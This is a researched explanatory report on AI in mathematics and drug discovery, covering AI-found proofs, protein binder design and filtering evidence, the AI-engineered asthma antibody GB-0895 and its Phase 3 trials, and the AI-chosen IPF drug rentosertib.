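Both sides have a point, and their claims are compatible. A bare proof is worth having because it establishes a fact, but most of the value of a great proof has usually come from the methods other people took from it. Tao's rule goes too far if it means withholding a verified result until someone can lecture on it, because other mathematicians can't explain a proof they haven't seen.

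Mathematicians' follow-up work on the October release is encouraging. One of the release's results rules out Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of certain relatives of the zeta function that would make prime numbers behave very strangely. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that within weeks, mathematicians were posting simpler and simpler proofs. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a version through conversations with OpenAI's Astra that Tao called "particularly elegant", and Barreto shortened the proof to three pages.

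So AI can help people understand proofs as well as produce them. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the new proofs, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck. But Landau-Siegel zeros are famous, and leading experts were eager to work on them. Most of the other October results will attract far fewer readers, so they may wait much longer for a good explanation.

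Some of the solutions may also take little work to understand. Bloom describes GPT-6 Astra's proof about trees, problem 548, as "surprisingly short and elegant". The proof counts the same collection of arrangements in two ways and compares the totals, a method that mathematics students learn early. But he considers the proof for problem 571 the hardest of the five, and expects that working out how it relates to earlier research will take some time.

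The dispute also concerns which abilities count. The mathematician Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that his colleagues have to work out what the good conjectures should be, as well as solve open problems. Daniel Litt, who sits on Epoch's editorial board, says that in his own research, discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder than proving them. An AI that solves a problem unaided must find such statements too, so the long proofs are some evidence of this skill. They are not evidence that AI can choose which questions are worth asking, because people posed the problems in both of Epoch's collections.

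Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI, has imagined working with an oracle that could settle any statement but not invent definitions. He wrote that a mathematician would immediately ask it a thousand questions, and that the work would be "very very different to modern mathematics". He doesn't expect people to stay ahead at inventing definitions for long, because he thinks AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years.

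## How does AI help to find a drug?

In drug discovery, AI suggests and ranks candidate molecules, and people test the highest-ranked ones in a laboratory. These tests are necessary because no program can reliably predict whether a new molecule will bind its target, let alone help a patient, whereas a computer can check many mathematical solutions. Benaich claims that better predictions improve the ranking and therefore the choice of designs to test.

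AI can help at four steps:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Patients' genetic and medical data, experiments on human cells | A ranked list of possible targets |
| Finding a small molecule | The target's structure, test results for known compounds | A short list of chemicals to make |
| Designing an antibody or other protein | The target's structure, the site to bind | Sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins |
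| Predicting binding | The target and one candidate | A 3D model of the two together, with confidence scores |

### Choosing a target

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro in 2018, divides drug discovery into three stages: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and testing the drug in patients. The first stage includes choosing a target. According to DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒，下一代药物发现还缺1000倍数据* (2026), which summarises an essay she published in August, AI's most visible progress has been in the second stage.

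Insitro starts with patients' genes, medical scans and molecular measurements, and uses a model to search them for signals linked to the disease. Researchers then alter human cells, for example by switching off one gene at a time, to see which changes reverse the signs of disease. They feed the results back into the model, which helps them choose the next experiments. In a talk abstract published by Oxford's Big Data Institute, Koller says such models should also identify groups of similar patients and predict a molecule's clinical effect.

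The cell experiments are necessary because patient data mostly show correlations. A protein may be abundant in patients only because the disease has damaged their tissue, in which case blocking the protein would not treat the disease. Insitro once dropped a target that its AI had ranked highly, after finding that the data did not show that the target caused the disease.

### Finding a small molecule

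Chemists can use AI to search a library of compounds or to generate new ones. A generative model learns from known molecules and outputs new structures, which other models score for properties such as binding and toxicity. Insilico used a generative model to design rentosertib.

钛媒体's *AI制药2026* describes how a team at China's Westlake University searched for a Covid-19 drug. The team first used conventional software to pick a few dozen compounds, measured how well they blocked an enzyme the virus needs, and trained a model on the results. It then screened a library of 49 billion compounds and found over a hundred promising ones, which AI narrowed to nine within days. Six of the nine strongly blocked the enzyme. That is an excellent rate, but there is no comparable figure for the compounds AI rejected, so it's unclear how much AI improved the choice.

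Docking programs predict how a small molecule fits into its target. In a test OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 93% at this task, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). OpenAI warned that memorised answers may have affected some of its benchmarks, so GPT-6.2's true lead could be smaller.

### Designing a protein

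Designers call a protein that attaches to a chosen target a binder. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies*, describe the usual process as generate, predict and filter:

1. Researchers give a generative model the target's structure and the site where the binder should attach. The model outputs a shape that fits the site.
2. A second model chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape. Some newer systems produce the shape and sequence together.
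3. A separate program, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, takes the sequence and the target and predicts how they fit together. It also scores its confidence in the result.
4. Researchers discard the designs that score badly and send the best ones to a laboratory.

Antibodies are harder to design because they bind their targets mainly with flexible loops, whose shapes are difficult to predict. But the Institute for Protein Design's *Teaching AI to build antibodies from scratch* reports that researchers can now use a computer to design an antibody's whole variable region, which contains these loops.

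AI can also modify an antibody that already works, which is easier than designing one from scratch. OpenAI's models redesigned the loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026).

### Do better predictions choose better designs?

Good evidence for Benaich's claim already existed in 2023, when the Baker Lab, a protein-design group at the University of Washington, found that filtering designs with AlphaFold 2 or a similar program, RoseTTAFold, increased the success rate about tenfold.

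Newer programs filter designs even better. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design* reanalysed 3,766 designs that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. It compared scores by their average precision, which is high when the true binders rank near the top. A score based on AlphaFold 3 had 1.4 times the average precision of an older, widely used score. Both scores ranked the same designs, so the improvement came from the predictions.

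*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) repeated the comparison on 3,532 designs from this dataset, of which 11% had bound. Average precision rose from 0.55 with AlphaFold 3 to 0.66 with three newer predictors combined, though the size of the gain is uncertain (95% interval for the gain: 0.02 to 0.26).

Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, then tested the combined score on new designs. Claude received a guide of about 16,000 words and a list of 16 targets. It chose a site on each target, ran open-source design programs, scored the results and submitted 30 ranked designs per target in each run. It made the scientific decisions without help. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing their ranks. One target clumped together and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

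The ranking helped. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound, compared with 28% of all designs in the same rankings. Claude had already discarded low-scoring candidates, so a comparison with unfiltered designs would probably have shown a larger benefit.

Claude also did well against entries in public design competitions. For RBX1, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound (31%), compared with 9 of 245 competition entries (4%). Claude beat the entrants on three more targets and roughly matched them on two. However, its reading list included results from four of the six competitions. Its design methods also differed from the entrants', so this comparison is weaker evidence of the predictions' value than the ranking is.

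For antibodies, the benefit is smaller. Liang and colleagues gathered laboratory results for 4,184 pairs of an antibody and a target, and ran each pair through four prediction programs. A laboratory that tests a random fifth of its candidates would find about 20% of the binders. When all the candidates were for the same target, choosing the fifth by each program's most effective score found 33–39%. When candidates for different targets were ranked together, most scores did worse than chance. AI designed only some of these antibodies, so the figures could differ for a set designed entirely by AI.

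Oddly, the best score measured confidence in the parts of the antibody outside the binding loops. Liang and colleagues suggest that this works because programs model those parts more reliably. The result may also mean that the score mostly identifies well-formed antibodies and is a poor measure of how they interact with the target.

Benaich is therefore right that predictions improve the choice of designs, but the improvement ranges from large for small proteins to modest for antibodies.

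Other studies report a hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind, for a whole design system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* covers small proteins designed for five targets, and *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* covers antibodies designed by a system called Chai-2. The table lists their results alongside Claude's.

| AI system | What it designed | Designs tested | Share that bound | Comparison |
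|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Small proteins for 15 targets | 1,320 | 27% | 49% of first-ranked designs |
| GPT-6.2 | Small proteins for 5 targets | 322 | 11% | 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model |
| Chai-2 | Antibodies for 52 targets | About 20 per target | 16% | More than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods |

These rates don't show which system is best. *ProtDBench* points out that studies define success differently, and some targets are much easier than others. 18 of GPT-6.2's 35 binders were for a single target. GPT-6.2 designed only the binders' shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino acids and selected which designs to test.

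### Where the predictions fail

AlphaFold 3 was trained on known structures, and it does considerably worse on antibody–target pairs that differ from them, according to *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes*. This is a serious weakness in drug discovery, where the most valuable targets are often the least studied. Similarity doesn't fully determine accuracy, though, because the model gets some unfamiliar pairs right and some familiar ones wrong.

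Claude's failures show both patterns. Only 3 of 90 designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein with no evolutionary history. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked either, although it is a well-known bacterial protein for which other researchers have made binders. The scores hardly predicted these failures. Median scores for the two targets were about 0.7, close to the 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound.

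Flexible targets are also difficult. In a test of redesigned antibody loops described in *Unified all-atom molecule generation with neural fields* (2025), 45% of the designs bound a rigid site and 2% bound a flexible one.

A high confidence score can also be a false positive. *Structural plausibility without binding specificity* used three programs to predict structures for 561,800 pairings of nanobodies and targets. The scores often failed to distinguish pairs that bind from pairs that don't.

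The scores are also weak predictors of how tightly a binder holds on. Among Claude's 354 binders, the correlation between score and binding strength was only 0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. Binding strength varied by a factor of more than 10,000, so the weak correlation matters a great deal when choosing a drug.

A useful antibody must also be stable, easy to produce and unlikely to clump. *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* describes a contest in which 113 teams tried to predict five such properties. The teams could train their models on 246 antibodies, and the organisers tested the models on 80 others. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as "limited model performance". AI can still design antibodies with good properties. *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision* reports that more than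 86% of the full-length antibodies designed by Chai-2 had properties comparable to those of approved or experimental drugs.

Repeated laboratory tests can make up for weak predictions. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed aptamers, short genetic strands that fold and bind a target, and received the test results after each round. For the muscle protein myoglobin, 20 of 196 designs (10%) bound in the first round. The rate fell to 4% in the second, as stricter tests excluded strands that bound the wrong things, then rose to 34% in the third (184 of 549). The agents also got more specialised tools after the first round, so feedback may not explain the whole gain.

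### What a higher hit rate saves

A company that wants ten binders must make and test an average of 1,000 designs at a hit rate of 1%, but only 100 at 10%. To be 95% sure of finding at least ten, it would need to test about 1,570 designs at the lower rate or 154 at the higher one.

Adaptyv's *Protein Design Competition* reports that Anthropic and Adaptyv, a testing laboratory, set aside over $1 million to test more than 5,000 designs, or about $200 each. At that price, the higher hit rate lowers the cost from $200,000 for 1,000 designs to $20,000 for 100.

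Computing costs offset part of the saving. Shanehsazzadeh allowed $10,000 of computing for each target that Claude worked on separately, while testing the resulting 30 designs would cost about $6,000 at Adaptyv's price. The example also slightly overstates AI's advantage. *Latent-X* (2025) puts the success rate of traditional screening below 1%, but traditional methods can test millions of molecules in bulk, for far less than $200 each.

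The later costs stay the same. The company still has to show that its binders don't bind to other proteins, work in living cells and are safe in animals. It must then learn to manufacture the drug and pay for human trials. $180,000 is less than 0.01% of ProMarket's $2.6 billion estimate for bringing one drug to market.

The benefit is greater for a small laboratory that can afford 100 tests but not 1,000, because it can now attempt projects it couldn't before. But an average hit rate doesn't guarantee success against any one target. At Claude's average of 27%, a laboratory would expect ten binders from about 37 designs, but against maltose-binding protein it would have found none in 90.

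### Profluent's gene editors

Benaich's example of progress is Profluent, a company in which his firm has invested. In 2024 Profluent released OpenCRISPR-1, an AI-designed gene editor that works in human cells. A gene editor is a protein that finds a chosen stretch of DNA and changes it, usually by cutting it. The best-known one, Cas9, comes from bacteria, and OpenCRISPR-1 differs from it in about 400 of its amino acids.

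Profluent uses protein language models, which resemble the models behind chatbots but learn from proteins instead of text. In April 2025 the company reported that larger models produced more diverse proteins that still worked in the laboratory. According to Fortune (2025), the larger models also used laboratory results to learn faster which properties researchers wanted, such as stability or tight binding.

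This is evidence that AI can design useful proteins, although it comes from the company itself. It supports Benaich's claim about molecular interactions only indirectly, because writing new protein sequences is a different task from predicting which of them will bind. A gene editor also has to cut DNA accurately as well as bind it. The independent tests of filtering are better evidence for his claim than the company he chose as an example.

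### What drug companies pay for

The Tempus and Noetik deals that Benaich names are payments for data and models, and they don't show that any drug works. Noetik supplies GSK with "virtual cells", which are models that predict how cells respond to a drug. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that current models of this kind still need checking in the laboratory, so they can help GSK choose experiments but can't replace them.

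Most of the money in AI drug deals is conditional. According to 钛媒体, the deals disclosed in the first half of 2026 are potentially worth over $50 billion, but only $1.8 billion of that, less than 4%, was payable upfront. Most of the rest depends on projects reaching agreed milestones. Drug companies evidently take AI seriously, but they leave most of the risk with the sellers.

### The shortage of data on human disease

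Koller thinks the industry is working on the wrong part of the problem. More than 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, and she blames this on targets that don't control the disease. She says AI is designing better and better drugs, but many of them are for the wrong target. If she is right, faster design will only bring those drugs to trial sooner.

She points out that the number of active drug projects rose from about 11,000 in the mid-2010s to 21,000 in 2024, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 to 30. Just 38 targets now account for roughly a quarter of all projects.

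Koller's remedy is more data on what happens in human cells when researchers deliberately change something. The largest collections cover hundreds of millions of cells, but they mostly record cells as they are. She estimates that a full map of cause and effect would take about 1,000 times as much data as exists now. A language model can't fill the gap by reading every paper, because most of the necessary experiments haven't been done.

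More computing can't speed up the biology either. Cells take time to grow, and Alzheimer's disease takes years to progress. AI can save 11–17% of development time, according to the essay.

Others in the industry agree that data are scarcer than models, though they don't all mean data on disease. The investor Boyang Wang, speaking of laboratory data in general, told 钛媒体 that the main change of 2026 was that companies had begun to admit this. Lai Caida, who runs the Chinese drug company METiS, said that building a useful dataset takes five or six years and around a million experiments. Eli Lilly appears to share their view. It lets more than 135 smaller companies use models trained on data that cost it over $1 billion, and in return their data help improve the models.

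Koller's diagnosis fits the evidence on binding. AI has become much better at finding molecules that attach to a target, but that doesn't show that the target matters. But she overstates her case when she blames bad targets for nearly all failures. Drugs also fail because they are toxic, the dose is wrong or the company runs out of money. The crowding around 38 targets also has a commercial explanation, since a proven target is a safer investment.

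She also has a commercial interest in the answer, because insitro's business is finding targets from this kind of data. The company has raised about $800 million and collected more than 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes) of data from cell experiments. As of August 2026, eight years after the company began, none of its own drugs had entered a human trial.

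## What is GB-0895, and what is its Phase 3 trial testing?

GB-0895 is an antibody for severe asthma, and its two Phase 3 trials are testing whether an injection every six months prevents asthma attacks. It blocks the same protein as tezepelumab, an approved drug given monthly. Generate:Biomedicines, a Massachusetts company that uses AI to develop protein drugs, engineered it.

AI improved the antibody, mainly by making it bind more tightly, but didn't choose its target. The work almost certainly started from an existing antibody. Nobody yet knows whether GB-0895 prevents attacks, and the first trial isn't due to finish until December 2028.

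### Severe asthma and the protein TSLP

People with asthma have inflamed airways that narrow too easily, which makes them wheeze, cough and run short of breath. Most can control the disease with inhaled steroids and with drugs that relax the muscles around the airways. People with severe asthma keep having attacks despite these treatments, and some of the attacks put them in hospital.

TSLP (thymic stromal lymphopoietin) is a signalling protein that helps to start the inflammation:

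1. Pollen, a virus or smoke irritates the cells lining the airways, and they release TSLP.
2. TSLP attaches to a receptor on immune cells, which then release other signals, including interleukin-5 and interleukin-13.
3. Interleukin-5 increases the number of eosinophils, white blood cells that can damage the airways. Interleukin-13 makes the airways produce more mucus and narrow more easily.

Tezepelumab, which AstraZeneca and Amgen sell as Tezspire, interrupts the second step. It attaches to TSLP where TSLP would otherwise attach to its receptor, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies Targeting Alarmins*. Because TSLP acts early, blocking it weakens several later signals.

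In a Phase 2b trial that ended in 2017, patients on tezepelumab had 61–71% fewer attacks than those on placebo, depending on the dose. *Monoclonal Antibodies and Airway Diseases* adds that the drug reduced attacks whether or not patients had many eosinophils.

Several companies are trying to reduce how often patients need injections. The Biotech Times' *Upstream Bio plans dual Phase 3 trials for verekitug in 2027* (2026) describes an antibody that patients would receive every three months. Depemokimab, which blocks interleukin-5, already needs only two injections a year, according to GSK's *Exdensur approved in Japan*.

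| Antibody | Company | What it blocks | Time between injections | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tezepelumab | AstraZeneca and Amgen | TSLP | 1 month | Approved |
| GB-0895 | Generate:Biomedicines | TSLP | 6 months | Phase 3 |
| Verekitug | Upstream Bio | The receptor for TSLP | 3 months | Phase 3 planned for early 2027 |
| Depemokimab | GSK | Interleukin-5 | 6 months | Approved in Japan |

### What did the AI do?

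Researchers had identified TSLP as a target before Generate:Biomedicines was founded in 2018, a year after the tezepelumab trial ended. *Severe Asthmatic Responses* recounts that geneticists had also linked a variant of the TSLP gene to asthma in children and adults.

GB-0895 appears to be an improved version of an existing antibody. When it announced the Phase 3 trials, Generate:Biomedicines (2025) described GB-0895 as "optimized using AI" and designed "to improve potency and half-life while retaining specificity", which implies an earlier antibody that already had these properties. The company says in its February 2026 prospectus that its platform can either start from existing proteins or design new ones from scratch, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it designed GB-0895 that second way. The announcement doesn't name the starting antibody.

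GB-0895's clearest improvement over tezepelumab is its affinity for TSLP, which is about 20 times as high, so it binds much more tightly. In the simplest model of binding, an antibody with 20 times the affinity blocks the same share of TSLP at a twentieth of the concentration. A drug's concentration halves about 4.3 times before it falls that far, so each dose could work for much longer. The body is more complicated than this model, but in laboratory tests on human blood cells, GB-0895 also blocked the effects of TSLP more strongly than a benchmark antibody did, according to *Potential of alarmin-targeted bispecific and combination therapies in airway disease*.

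AI deserves less credit for how long the antibody stays in the body. GB-0895 contains a standard modification called YTE, which protein engineers introduced in the early 2000s. It replaces three amino acids in the antibody's tail so that the tail binds more tightly to a receptor that protects antibodies from being broken down in cells. Fierce Biotech's *Generate plans $425M IPO to bankroll antibody's phase 3 asthma trials* attributes the long half-life to engineering with AI's help, and Generate makes a similar claim. AI may have contributed, but YTE probably accounts for much of the longer half-life.

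Even the tighter binding doesn't prove that AI was necessary. Engineers have long improved antibodies by making many variants and keeping the best, and Generate's platform also relies on large-scale laboratory tests. The company hasn't published a comparison with a conventional search for the same antibody, so outsiders can't tell how much time AI saved or how much it improved the antibody.

### What difference does a proven target make?

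A proven target greatly improves a drug's odds of succeeding in trials. Daphne Koller, the founder of insitro, blames most failures in human trials on targets that don't control the disease, and tezepelumab's success has largely removed that risk for GB-0895. The main remaining risks are that the new antibody stops working in less than six months or has side effects that tezepelumab lacks.

Generate skipped Phase 2, the usual first test of benefit. Generate:Biomedicines' *Are you living with severe asthma?* explains that the company did so, with the support of US and European regulators, because TSLP was well validated and the Phase 1 results were good. The decision is reasonable, but it makes reaching Phase 3 weaker evidence for GB-0895 than for most drugs. Benaich's phrase "late-stage clinical development" is correct, but readers could easily assume that the drug had already passed a mid-stage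 trial.

Skipping Phase 2 also helps explain the drug's fast progress. Mike Nally, Generate's chief executive, presents the antibody's arrival in Phase 3 "within just four years" as evidence of what AI-based design can do. Phase 1 began in December 2023, according to AI Analytics' *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 in Adults With Mild to Moderate Asthma*, and Phase 3 began two years later. Tezepelumab's Phase 2b trial alone took more than three years. GB-0895 avoided that delay because of what other companies had already learned about TSLP, not because of AI.

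If GB-0895 succeeds, it will be good evidence that an antibody engineered with AI can become a useful medicine, but it will provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat a disease. A failure could be more informative about the engineering, because the target is known to work, so the antibody itself would be the most likely cause.

### What did the first human trial find?

The Phase 1 trial tested GB-0895 in 96 people with mild-to-moderate asthma in the UK, Germany and the United States. Of these, 69 received the drug and 27 a placebo. Most had a single injection, either 10 to 1,200 milligrams of the drug or a placebo, while 16 had two injections 12 weeks apart.

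*GB-0895, a high-affinity anti-TSLP mAb* (Singh, Szenes and colleagues, 2025) first estimated the drug's half-life at about 89 days. Fuller results in Generate Biomedicines' *Form 8-K* (August 2026) put it at about 98 days for the 300-milligram dose. At that rate, a little over a quarter of the drug is left after six months, compared with less than 1% for an antibody with a typical half-life of three weeks.

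The researchers also tracked four markers of inflammation: eosinophils in the blood, nitric oxide in the breath, interleukin-5 and interleukin-13. A single dose of 300 milligrams reduced all four for at least six months, and larger doses did no better. The two smallest doses, 10 and 30 milligrams, had weaker effects.

Generate Biomedicines says the reductions are comparable to those from monthly tezepelumab. If so, the antibody's tighter binding makes the effect last longer but not stronger, and the main advantage for patients would be two injections a year instead of about 12. The comparison is across separate trials, whose patients may have differed.

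Side effects were about as common with the placebo as with the drug:

| | GB-0895 (69 people) | Placebo (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any adverse event | 66 (96%) | 26 (96%) |
| Serious adverse event | 1 (1%) | 2 (7%) |
| Reaction at the injection site | 10 (14%) | 4 (15%) |

An adverse event is any medical problem during the trial, whatever its cause, so nearly everyone has one over many months. The most common was a cold, which 39% of people on the drug caught. The company attributes none of the serious events to GB-0895, and the reactions at the injection site were all mild.

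These results are reassuring about common side effects but not about rare ones. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 100 has about a 50% chance of not appearing in a group of 69 people.

The bigger limitation is that the trial couldn't test whether GB-0895 prevents attacks, because its participants had milder, controlled asthma and would have had few attacks anyway. Tezepelumab reduces both the markers and the attacks, so GB-0895 probably will too, but only a trial in people with severe asthma can confirm this.

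Generate is also testing the antibody in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that smoking often causes. Thirty people with the disease received GB-0895 and ten received a placebo. The same four markers fell for at least six months, but this trial was also too small to measure the effect on attacks.

### How do the Phase 3 trials work?

The programme consists of two nearly identical trials, SOLAIRIA-1 and SOLAIRIA-2, which cover slightly different countries. Together they need 1,572 patients, which Generate Biomedicines rounds to 1,600. The table takes the design from the company and the dates from the American Lung Association's *SOLAIRIA-1* and *SOLAIRIA-2* listings.

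| | Design |
|---|---|
| Patients | 786 per trial, aged 12 to 80, with severe uncontrolled asthma |
| Treatment | 300 milligrams under the skin every six months, on top of usual medicines |
| Comparison | Placebo, also on top of usual medicines |
| Assignment | Random, with two patients on the drug for each one on placebo |
| Length | 52 weeks of treatment, then 38 weeks of follow-up or an optional extension |
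| Primary endpoint | Average number of asthma attacks per patient per year |
| Start | December 2025 (SOLAIRIA-1) and January 2026 (SOLAIRIA-2) |
| Expected finish | 1 December 2028 (SOLAIRIA-1) and 1 January 2029 (SOLAIRIA-2) |

To qualify, patients must have had at least two attacks in the past year that needed steroids by mouth or injection, despite taking medium or high doses of inhaled steroids. They must also have reduced lung function and poorly controlled symptoms. Such patients are likely to have more attacks during the trial, which makes a difference between the drug and the placebo easier to detect.

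In one of depemokimab's two Phase 3 trials, for example, patients on the drug averaged 0.56 attacks a year and those on placebo averaged 1.08, according to *Twice-Yearly Depemokimab in Severe Asthma with an Eosinophilic Phenotype*. That is a 48% reduction, or about one attack avoided per patient every two years. But neither trial found a significant improvement in a standard score of how much breathing problems affect patients' lives.

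Patients who have fewer attacks therefore may not feel much better from day to day. The SOLAIRIA trials will measure this separately, through lung function, symptoms and quality of life. They will also count attacks among patients with fewer than 300 eosinophils per microlitre of blood. This group matters commercially as well as medically, because depemokimab's trials covered only asthma with raised eosinophils, while GB-0895 might help a wider range of patients.

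Running two trials makes a lucky result less likely to mislead. If a useless drug had a 5% chance of appearing to work in each trial, it would appear to work in both only about once in 400 times. Having more participants will also provide more safety data, since about 1,050 people will receive GB-0895 during the main year of treatment.

The long follow-up is useful because the drug leaves the body slowly. Its half-life is 98 days, so 95% of a dose takes about 14 months to clear, and a patient who has a bad reaction can't get rid of the drug quickly. Patients who decline the extension stay under observation until week 90, which is 64 weeks after their second injection, when only about 4% of that dose should remain.

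The trials' main weakness as a test of AI is that they compare GB-0895 with a placebo and not with tezepelumab, a monthly antibody that doctors can already prescribe. They will show whether GB-0895 works, but not whether it prevents attacks as well as tezepelumab. A company can't easily isolate AI's contribution in a human trial, but a direct comparison would at least test whether the new antibody is better than the existing one.

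### Where do the trials stand?

Benaich was right that GB-0895 was recruiting in Phase 3. Generate Biomedicines' *Form 8-K* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that regulators in 33 of the 42 planned countries had approved the trials, and that recruitment was under way in all six planned regions. The company didn't give the number of patients enrolled. DecenTrialz's *Phase 3 Study of GB-0895 Therapy in Adolescents and Adults* listed 67 research sites for SOLAIRIA-1 that month.

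Treatment lasts a year, so the last patient in SOLAIRIA-1 must start by early December 2027 for the trial to finish on schedule, and slow recruitment would delay the results.

Competition has grown since Benaich's report came out. In November 2026 the Swiss company Windward raised $175 million by selling shares to the public, and another $50 million from the drug company Sanofi. Windward is developing another possible competitor to Tezspire, according to *Windward prices $175M IPO to advance China-licensed lung drugs* (Wu, 2026). Tezspire may also gain a third approved use, after a successful trial in an inflammatory disease of the esophagus, reported in August in *New data could widen use of AstraZeneca, Amgen immune disease drug* (Alvarado, 2026).

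Generate also needs more money. It raised $400 million when it went public in February 2026, according to Renaissance Capital (2026), of which it had set aside $300 million for the two trials, or about $190,000 per patient. At the end of June it had $457 million, which it expected to last into the first half of 2028. SOLAIRIA-1 is due to finish at least five months later.

In October the Danish company Zealand Pharma agreed to pay Generate $30 million upfront to design proteins for obesity and related diseases, and nearly $1.2 billion more if the work reaches certain milestones, according to The Biotech Times' *Zealand Pharma and Generate Biomedicines partner on AI protein drugs* (2026). The upfront payment would cover less than six weeks of Generate's cash spending at its rate in the first half of 2026.

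## What is rentosertib, and how strong is the evidence for it?

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a lung disease that usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong-listed company that sells AI software and develops its own drugs, used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. Rentosertib is therefore a fuller test of AI than GB-0895, which blocks a target that other researchers had already validated.

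The evidence that rentosertib works is promising but limited. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, average lung capacity rose in the group that took the largest single dose and fell in the placebo group, but each group had only about 18 people. A larger, year-long trial is under way, and Insilico expects the first results in December 2029.

### A disease that drugs can only slow

After an injury, cells called fibroblasts repair the lung by producing collagen and other fibres. In IPF they keep producing these fibres, for reasons nobody fully understands. The lungs stiffen and hold less air, and the damage is irreversible. Most patients are over 60. Median survival without treatment is two to three years, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024).

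The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two drugs for IPF, nintedanib and pirfenidone, in 2014. Nintedanib blocks the receptors for several growth factors. Pirfenidone reduces TGF-β, a signalling protein that drives fibroblasts to form scar tissue. A third drug, nerandomilast, has since been approved, but all three only slow the disease, according to *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*.

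According to an article in Drug Discovery News, nintedanib and pirfenidone have side effects and limited benefits, but will be hard to displace because they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper. A new drug will have to be clearly better, or provide an added benefit when patients take it alongside them.

Researchers usually judge IPF drugs by their effect on forced vital capacity (FVC). Doctors generally regard a fall of 2–6% as clinically significant, according to the medical news outlet AJMC (2024). For someone who can blow out 2.5 litres, that is 50 to 150 millilitres. FVC is quick to measure, but it depends partly on how hard the patient blows. It is also only an indirect measure of what patients want, which is to breathe more easily and live longer.

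### How AI picked TNIK

Ren and colleagues, most of whom worked for Insilico, used the company's target-finding software, PandaOmics:

1. They gave it molecular data from the tissue of patients with fibrosis, such as which genes were active.
2. Several algorithms scored each gene. Some looked at how its activity changed in diseased tissue or how its protein interacted with others. Others searched research papers, clinical trials and grant applications.
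3. The researchers limited the search to kinases and receptor kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group. They also filtered for novelty and for how easily a small molecule could block the protein.
4. TNIK ranked first among the five top candidates.

To test PandaOmics, the researchers trained its models only on data from before a certain date, then checked whether the models could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. This shows whether the software can predict what will interest the industry, but it is weak evidence that the chosen targets will work, because most drugs that interest the industry fail in patients.

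TNIK relays signals inside cells. *Most Promising Emerging Therapies for Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes it as an essential activator of the Wnt pathway, which influences how cells multiply and specialise. Ren and colleagues found that the TNIK gene was more active in scarred lungs than in healthy ones, including in the cells that produce scar tissue, but this correlation does not show that TNIK causes scarring.

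Their laboratory experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. Reducing TNIK in a line of lung cells reversed some of the changes that TGF-β produces. The finished drug also reduced fibrosis in mice and rats. But as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, earlier IPF targets have not led to effective treatments, so promising results in cells and animals are a poor guide to what will happen in patients.

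### How new was the target?

Insilico Medicine (2026) calls TNIK a "novel AI-identified target" in its July announcement. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, calls it "a well-characterized target", and both descriptions are partly right.

Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, as Insilico acknowledges in *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the project. Other groups had made molecules that block it and published its structure with two of those molecules attached. Scientists had also linked TNIK to several signalling pathways that drive fibrosis. But according to Ren and colleagues, nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

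AI therefore linked a known protein, TNIK, to a disease that might be treated by targeting it. This was useful, and more original than improving an antibody against a proven target. But people chose to search among kinases and told the software to favour novel ones, so the AI did not identify TNIK entirely by itself.

*TRAF2 regulates the progression of pulmonary fibrosis through β-catenin-Snail signaling pathway* reports that KY05009, a different TNIK blocker, reduced lung scarring caused by radiation in mice. Radiation damage in mice is not the same disease as IPF, but the result gives some support for TNIK as a target and makes it less likely that rentosertib's effect in animals was unique to that compound.

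### How AI designed the molecule

A kinase takes phosphate from a molecule called ATP, which sits in a pocket on the enzyme. A drug that fills the pocket keeps ATP out and stops the enzyme from working. But people have hundreds of kinases with similar pockets, and a drug that blocks many of them can cause side effects.

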